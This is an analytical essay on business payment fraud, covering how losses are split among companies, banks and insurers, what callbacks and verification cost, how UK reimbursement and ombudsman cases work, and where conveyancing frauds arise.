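| Organizations that experienced payment fraud | Revenue under $1 billion | Revenue of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
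| Suffered a financial loss | 48% | 66% |
| Recovered none of the money | 24% | 19% |
| Recovered some, but less than 10% | 24% | 12% |

In AFP's survey, 48% of smaller organizations recovered less than 10% of the money they lost, or none of it, compared with 31% of larger ones. The evidence is weaker for AFP's conclusion that smaller organizations are "far more likely" to absorb the full loss. 24% of them did, compared with 19% of larger ones, and with a few hundred respondents that difference could easily be chance. AFP credits larger companies' better systems for detecting fraud and recovering money. A bank may also work harder to recall a payment for one of its biggest customers.

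The figures include forged checks, for which the bank is often legally liable, so they probably overstate how much a company recovers when its own clerk wires money to a thief. It is also unclear how AFP classified the many organizations that were targeted but lost nothing.

### Insurance that depends on the callback

A company can insure against losses from "social-engineering fraud", in which an employee is deceived into paying. But this cover commonly has its own limit of $100,000 or $250,000, far below the limit for other computer crime such as hacking.

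Mississippi Silicon, a manufacturer, lost about $1 million when a fraudster posing as a supplier sent it new bank details. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the smaller limit applied because the company's employees had knowingly made the transfers. Three employees had taken part in approving them under a dual authorization process meant to prevent such losses, and their involvement helped to show that the company had consented to the transfers.

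Courts have sometimes read insurance policies more generously. Medidata, a software company, lost $4.8 million in 2014 to fraudsters posing as its president and a lawyer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Medidata's computer-fraud insurance covered the loss, because the fraudsters had manipulated the email system to make their messages look genuine. That reasoning may not extend to a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, because the call doesn't interfere with the company's computers.

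Coverage can also depend on whom the fraudster impersonated. In March 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed a law firm's suit against its insurer over a fraudulent wire transfer. The policy covered impersonation of an existing client or business partner, but the fraudster had posed as a new client (Souter, 2026, *Court dismisses cyber coverage suit over fraudulent wire transfer*). Under similar wording, a manufacturer might be covered if a fraudster posed as its regular steel supplier, but not if the fraudster invented a new one.

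Some insurance policies pay only if the company verified the instruction before sending the money, for example by calling a number already on file. Star Title, a Florida title company, had a policy that required it to verify wire instructions under its own procedures. It lost its claim in 2022 after a fraudster posed as a mortgage lender, which the court did not count as an employee, customer, client or vendor under the policy.

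A callback condition can remove most of the cover a company thought it had bought. In the earlier example, 24 of every 100 frauds got through, 20 because staff did not call properly and 4 despite a proper call. A policy with a strict callback condition would cover only those 4, so it would not protect the company against staff mistakes in making the calls. The insurer has a good reason for the condition, since without it a company could save the cost of callbacks and leave the insurer with the losses.

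### Putting the loss on the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society avoids paying for more expensive ones. Niemeyer and Wynn recount a similar argument in the official commentary on Article 4A, that it is fair to leave the loss with the person who dealt with the impostor because that person could have avoided it by not using an unverified account number.

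The principle would point to Studco bearing the October loss and the credit union bearing the losses from November. Before the first payment, a callback to Olympic would have cost the two companies about $16 in labour. Having the credit union read all its warnings would have cost about $150,000 a year, so Studco could clearly have prevented the loss more cheaply. By November, the credit union had an open investigation into Taylor's account, and a quick look at one stored report could have saved more than $150,000. A fixed rule spares the courts from reconstructing these facts and lets everyone know the risks in advance, but it left the credit union with little financial reason to read its warnings.

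The principle also works badly for precautions that no single party can take. A payee-name check, which costs almost nothing per payment, would have warned Studco that the account wasn't Olympic's. JPMorgan Chase could not have offered that check without the credit union's cooperation, and neither institution would have gained much from it while Studco bore the loss.

Sharing the loss would give both the bank and the company a reason to act, although a company that expects a refund might stop checking. The manufacturer spends $10,000 a year on callbacks, which prevent an average of $56,000 in losses. If banks refunded half of its losses, the callbacks would still save it $28,000 before subtracting their cost. They would cost more than they saved only if banks refunded more than 82% of losses, or more than 64% if the manufacturer received one fraudulent request a year instead of two.

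On these assumptions, Britain could extend reimbursement to larger companies at 50% without removing their reason to call suppliers. The 88% that payment firms repay on consumer claims would be too high for this manufacturer. Consumers are different because most have no supplier records to check and losing their savings could ruin them.

### Whether telecoms firms and platforms should pay

Banks reply that they often aren't the ones who can prevent fraud most cheaply either. UK Finance complains that banks are the only sector that must reimburse victims, while other companies profit from fraud on their platforms. It wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute money as well as information, and the government to make online marketplaces verify sellers.

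UK Finance points out that two-thirds of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases begin online, but these account for only 32% of losses, and where a fraud begins doesn't show who could stop it most cheaply. It has better evidence from a trial with a major platform, in which sharing intelligence improved the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Removing an advert protects everyone who would have seen it, whereas a bank has to question each victim separately. The banks' argument is therefore strong for investment and purchase scams.

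The case for making phone, email and social media companies bear losses is much weaker for frauds against finance departments, which need no advert. A phone company can block calls that falsely display the director's number, but it can't be expected to know whether the voice is the director's. An email provider might detect a break-in at a supplier's mailbox, but the payer's callback would also catch frauds sent from a lookalike address. Making social networks pay for fraudulent adverts would barely change the steel buyer's risk.

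The EU has accepted part of the banks' argument. Its new rules cover some telecoms and hosting providers as well as very large online platforms, according to PwC Legal. The European Parliament says a platform that has been told about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will be liable to payment providers that refunded the victims.

Like Article 4A, this rule makes liability depend on knowledge, but an outsider's report can supply that knowledge. A platform therefore can't protect itself by leaving its warnings unread. American lawmakers could adapt the idea for receiving banks by treating an automatic warning as knowledge when the payment is large and the names are completely different. That rule would have given 1st Advantage a reason to look at Studco's first payment.

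## Who pays for the checking and the waiting

Nearly all the payments that companies and banks check are genuine, so most of the cost of checking falls on people no fraudster has approached. Liability rules determine who loses the stolen money, but not who pays for the clerk's phone call or the supplier's wait. The table divides the central British estimate of £72 million a year among four groups.

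| £ million a year | Time | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 16 | −4 | 12 |
| Payees, such as suppliers | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Customers whose payments a bank questions | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Banks | 31 | 0 | 31 |

The payers' figure for waiting is negative because they earn interest on money they haven't yet sent. Payers spend more than twice as much on staff time as payees do, but payees bear the larger total cost because they lose about £8 million in interest. That result depends on the assumption that 5% of checked business payments arrive a day late. If checks never made a payment late, payers would bear £16 million of the cost and payees £7 million.

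### Accounts staff, suppliers and small firms

American title companies, which confirm who owns a property and often handle the money when it is sold, can spend considerable staff time preventing fraud. Their trade body, ALTA (2026), surveyed 449 people in the business, and more than half spent at least 11 hours a month on it. Eleven hours a month is about 7% of a full-time job, or $4,800 a year per employee at average office wages. The hours also cover forged deeds and identity theft, so payment checks alone take less.

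A supplier has little choice but to answer a callback, because refusing would delay its own payment. If a steel supplier with 200 customers changes banks, it would spend about 27 hours on these calls, at a cost of roughly $970. It could try to recover this through higher prices, but with $10 million in annual sales, the increase would be about 0.01%, too small for customers to notice.

Small firms pay more per check because they spread fixed costs over fewer payments. Suppose each clerk needs four hours of training a year, which costs $146. For a manufacturer with five clerks and 1,000 account changes a year, training adds 73 cents to each $11 callback. For a builder with one bookkeeper and 20 changes, it adds more than $7, for a total of about $18. The builder's callback is still worth making when $50,000 is at risk, but it needs a higher fraud rate to break even, 1 request in 1,500 compared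 with about 1 in 2,400 for the manufacturer.

Small firms also have fewer people to divide duties among, so the owner usually becomes the second approver. More than 90% of American title companies are small businesses, according to ALTA, but many of them send six-figure payments.

### Customers whose payments a bank stops

According to Frontier Economics, the Payment Systems Regulator had expected extra friction and delayed payments to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. The £14 million for bank customers falls within that range, but the range covers only the increase caused by mandatory reimbursement, so it is weak support for the £14 million figure.

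Some customers face far more checks and delays than others. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrates its checks on people who aren't "very tech savvy" and older people with large balances. The break-even rule supports this if these customers are more likely to be defrauded or have more to lose. But if 75% to 95% of alerts are false alarms, banks question between 3 and 19 customers with genuine payments for every one facing a scam, and a disproportionate number of those questioned will be older. A freeze can be especially hard on someone housebound who relies on online banking.

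Genuine but unusual payments cause similar trouble. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5669140* describes a woman who phoned HSBC in April 2024 to send just over £70,000 to solicitors, four days before she was due to complete the purchase of a commercial property. HSBC said she had failed its security questions and told her to visit a branch, but she was away from home because her mother had just died. She had in fact answered correctly, and the bank's records were wrong. Her business partner bought the property without her.

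The ombudsman awarded her £1,070 for wasted costs and £750 for distress and disappointment. She had also asked for £25,000 as her share of the property's rise in value. The ombudsman refused, partly because nobody had yet made that profit and partly because she had agreed to her partner's purchase.

Customers usually get less compensation, or none, when the bank had a good reason to check. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4919193*, the ombudsman found that RBS was entitled to restrict an account and question a very large overseas payment for a property. The ombudsman also could not compensate the customer's daughter for her phone bill, because only the effect on the customer counted. In another of the Service's decisions, *DRN-5796304*, HSBC offered £500 to a customer who had taken a morning off work to chase a delayed payment for a vehicle. These cases come from people who pursued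 a complaint, so they are weak evidence about the typical delay, but they suggest that customers bear most of the cost of a false alarm that the bank handled properly.

### A house purchase

Suppose a buyer in England agrees to pay £300,000 for a house. When the two sides exchange contracts, which makes the sale binding, the buyer sends a 10% deposit of £30,000 to their own solicitor. On completion day, when the buyer gets the keys, that solicitor sends the other £270,000, most of it from the mortgage lender, to the seller's solicitor. A criminal who has been reading the emails can divert either payment by sending false bank details.

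Victims reported 143 such frauds in the year to March 2025 and lost £11.7 million, according to the City of London Police. The 140 that involved homes had an average loss of £78,393. There are roughly a million home sales a year, so that is about one reported fraud for every 7,000 sales, or about £11 lost per sale.

The buyer makes the first checks. The Law Society's *Payment diversion fraud*, written with the police and the solicitors' regulator, advises buyers to get the firm's bank details in person or by phone at the start. Before sending the full amount, they should call the firm and make a small test payment. The test is useful only if the buyer confirms by phone that the real solicitor received the money, since a fraudster would also confirm it by email. These checks might take the buyer half an hour.

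The buyer's solicitor checks the account of the seller's solicitor, often through a service called Lawyer Checker, and charges the buyer for the check. Wilsons' *Residential Property Disbursements* lists this at £10 plus VAT, and Gilson Gray's *Menu of Additional Fees* has a similar £10 charge. SAM Conveyancing's *What is Lawyer Checker?* gives a price of £19. It also describes a case in which the check first raised suspicion about bank details that a fraudster had probably altered on the morning of completion. The client would otherwise have lost nearly £400,000.

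One such fee is about as large as the average reported loss per sale. It could still be worth paying, because losses would presumably be higher if solicitors stopped checking.

The seller's solicitor has to repay the seller's mortgage, which gives criminals another payment to divert. LMS's *Fraud Alert* advises conveyancers to verify the lender's bank details and the amount owed using contact information they already trust. A callback costs about £9 in labour, a small part of the legal bill.

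#### If the money arrives late

A missed completion can cost far more than all these checks. Under the standard contract terms reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Late Completion Clause in Contracts*, the side more at fault for the delay pays interest, which for a buyer is charged on the price minus the deposit. The rate is typically four percentage points above a bank's base rate, according to PastPaperHero's *Remedies for delayed completion*, a study guide for trainee solicitors. At 8%, interest on £270,000 is £59 a day.

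Under common terms, money that arrives after 2 p.m. also counts as arriving on the next working day. If a bank releases the payment at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the buyer can owe three days' interest, or about £178.

If the lender's payment arrives late, the seller may demand more than interest from the buyer. The Law Society describes a sale in which the mortgage money arrived a day late and the buyer's solicitor added a day's interest. The seller's solicitor refused to hand over the transfer deed until the buyer also paid for a wasted removal van and other expenses.

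Many sellers buy another house the same day, so one late payment can delay a whole chain of sales. If every house costs the same, a household in the middle receives as much interest from its buyer as it owes to its seller. But each household still pays for its own removal van and somewhere to sleep.

A longer delay puts the deposit at risk. A judgment published by the National Archives quotes a standard clause allowing the side that is ready to complete to give the other 10 working days' notice. A buyer who still hasn't paid by then may lose the 10% deposit, according to Witan Solicitors' *A Buyer's and Seller's Guide to Late Completion Penalty*. Britain's payment holds last at most four business days, so a hold alone is unlikely to cost the buyer the £30,000 deposit.

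If the buyer's own bank used that power to hold the payment, it would have to cover the £178 in interest, but probably not the costs of the van or the hotel. The buyer has a weaker claim if the delayed money comes from the lender or the solicitor, because the rule protects the payer, and the buyer isn't the payer in that case.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598308* shows how a family can bear the whole cost. A man was due to complete a house purchase on Friday 28 June 2024, and his family drove nine hours to their new home. Santander had sent the mortgage money on the Wednesday, but further checks followed and the solicitor's bank did not credit it until the next Tuesday. The family spent the weekend in temporary accommodation. The ombudsman rejected the complaint because Santander had sent the money on time and did not control when the other bank would credit it.

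Before Britain's longer time limit for holds took effect in October 2024, property professionals predicted more cases like this. *Bank delays could put paid to simultaneous exchange and completion*, in Today's Conveyancer, reported worries about missed completions. Propertymark's *Fears that suspicious payment powers could delay property transactions* described the risk that banks would block genuine purchases.

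Buyers can reduce the risk by drawing the mortgage a day early. On a £210,000 mortgage at 5%, that costs £29 in interest. If a late completion would cost £1,200 in interest, removal and lodging, the extra day is worth paying for if it prevents a missed completion at least once in about 41 purchases. Far fewer than one in 41 payments trigger an alert, but a six-figure transfer to a new payee is probably more likely to trigger one than the average payment.

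### Whether customers pay through fees or slower service

Solicitors' account-check fees are the clearest evidence that customers pay for verification, but a fee can exceed the firm's cost. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Residential conveyancing thematic review* found that 37% of firms weren't open about their mark-up on bank transfers. Some charged up to ten times what the bank charged them. The review also found that 34% of firms omitted some fees that a client could reasonably expect from their first quote, which makes it hard for buyers to compare prices.

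American companies may be able to profit from the checks. Artreche (2026), in *The 2026 State of Wire Fraud Report is here*, reports that 85% of consumers surveyed by CertifID would pay extra for protection against wire fraud. *Wire Fraud Protection Now Seen As Both Necessity And Revenue Stream* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026) puts the share willing to pay $101 or more at 43%. People often overstate what they would pay, and CertifID sells this protection.

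Judging by CertifID's other figures, such a fee could still be reasonable. The company says it checked 1.46 million wires in 2025 and blocked $283 million in fraud, an average of $194 per wire checked. Even if criminals would have kept only half of that, the check would save $97 per wire. CertifID decides for itself which blocked wires count as fraud, so the real saving could be much smaller.

Banks' costs are harder to trace. Several large payment firms told Frontier Economics that they absorb the costs of the reimbursement policy in their pricing or spread them across customers, but they gave no figures. Others described lower profit margins and less money for new products. Frontier's figure of £44 million to £56 million a year comes to about £1 for each British adult, so even if banks passed on all of it, the change would be hard to see in account fees or interest rates.

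Customers may notice slower service more easily than higher prices. Open Banking lets customers pay from a bank account through another company's website or app, and one firm gave Frontier Economics examples of these payments that took between 6 and 16 screens. When one bank began requiring a card reader for first payments to a merchant, the share of customers who completed the payment fell by about 10 percentage points. The same firm supplied all this evidence and has an interest in fewer checks, and the overall completion rates it shared looked fairly stable.

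### When one company's check affects others

A callback costs the payer about $11 and the supplier about $5, but the payer has no direct reason to count the supplier's $5. The payer may also ignore how the call affects other possible victims. Everyone gains if it deters criminals, but if it sends them to another company, that company loses.

Let B be the payer's average saving from checking a fraudulent request, and X the average gain to everyone else, which is negative if others lose. If p is the chance that a request is fraudulent:

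The payer gains from calling when p × B > $11

Everyone together gains when p × (B + X) > $16

The payer therefore calls too often if X is less than 5/11 (about 45%) of B, and too rarely if X is more. In the table, B is the earlier saving of $28,000.

| Effect on everyone else, per fraudulent request | Payer breaks even at | Everyone together breaks even at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others lose $14,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 875 | Too many calls |
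| None | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,750 | Too many calls |
| Others gain $14,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,600 | Slightly too few |
| Others gain $28,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 3,500 | Too few |

The difference matters only for requests whose fraud rate lies between the two break-even points. The manufacturer, with 2 fraudulent requests in 1,000, should make the verification call in every row of the table. Excessive checking is more likely for small payments, or when a cautious buyer calls again about an account it has already verified.

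The supplier's own gain is part of X. If a diverted payment would cost the supplier $5,000 in delays and disputes, and the callback stops 80% of frauds, the supplier gains an average of $4,000 per fraudulent request. Companies that make as many callbacks as they answer also get back the time they spend answering, unlike a small supplier that sells to many large buyers.

Beyond that, whether X is positive depends on how criminals respond. Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 to break into a supplier's mailbox and arrange an account, and each attempt brings in $5,000 on average when no company makes callbacks. If callbacks stop 80% of frauds, attempts stop being profitable once three-quarters of companies make them. The remaining quarter are then safe without spending anything, which tempts other companies to stop making callbacks.

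A company that calls to verify requests protects other companies only if criminals can't tell which companies call. If they can, they will target the ones that don't. A company that keeps quiet about its procedures therefore probably does more for others than one that advertises them.

British consumer fraud shows how large this shift could be. Frontier Economics estimates that fraud covered by mandatory reimbursement may have fallen by £91 million a year, counting scams that victims had not yet reported. Over roughly the same period, scams that sent consumers' money abroad, which the policy doesn't cover, grew by £39 million. If the policy caused all of that growth, criminals recovered about 43% of what they had lost, and the policy's net benefit was between −£4 million and £8 million. Some of the growth would probably have happened without the policy, so 43% is a high estimate for overseas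 payments, but it excludes cryptocurrency scams, which also grew.

Banks that receive stolen money have been more likely to check too little, because the payer or the payer's bank used to bear most of the loss. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that in the first half of 2024, smaller receiving firms had fraud rates 41 times those of the 14 largest banking groups, by value. The smaller firms may serve riskier customers, but weak checks on new accounts would also produce such a gap. Payers everywhere have to check more because some banks check too little. Britain's equal split of reimbursement costs may narrow the gap in fraud rates between large and small firms.

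### Shared registries and common standards

Making payers compensate suppliers for each callback would correct the incentive, but sending and processing a $5 bill could cost more than $5. Reducing the number of calls is more practical. With a shared registry, a supplier would prove once that it owns an account, and every customer could look up the record.

For the steel supplier, 200 callbacks cost about $3,200 across all the companies involved. If one thorough verification cost $100 and each lookup cost $1, using a registry instead would cost $300. For a supplier with five customers, a registry would cost $105, more than the $80 for callbacks. As with a shared portal, one false entry could redirect payments from all 200 customers. The registry would therefore need to confirm each change with the supplier through a contact it already held, and wait before showing the new account.

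American title insurers already run services that do some of this checking. ALTA's *FNF's ionFraud Adds Account Verification as Wire Fraud Claims Costs Climb* (2026) describes a service that compares an account with the insurer FNF's history of wires, a national database of bank accounts, and a list of accounts known to have received stolen money. Title agents can use it at the start of a sale or just before sending the money. First American Title's *5 common fraud schemes and how title agents can avoid them* promotes a rival service that confirms who owns an account without involving the payee, who therefore bears none of the cost.

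Each insurer has a commercial reason to keep its payment history private, because better data helps it win agents from its rivals. But a criminal whom one insurer has caught can use the same account to defraud another insurer's customers. Sharing only a list of suspect accounts would prevent much of this fraud while keeping customer data private. Insurers would also need a quick way to remove honest people from the list, since a single false alarm could otherwise block their payments everywhere.

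Common standards could also save work after a fraud. British banks handle reimbursement claims through two computer systems, and some firms still use email, so staff may have to enter the same claim more than once. Frontier Economics reports that joining fees may keep smaller firms out of the shared systems. Charging per claim instead would make it easier for them to join. It would also help the large banks, whose staff spend time chasing firms that haven't joined.

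For house purchases, solicitors could adopt a simpler standard and promise never to change their bank details during a sale. The Law Society already tells buyers that law firms rarely change them. If firms that moved banks also finished existing sales through the old account, buyers could treat any message about new details as fraudulent. The firm would have to keep two accounts open for a few months, but nobody would need to phone about the change.
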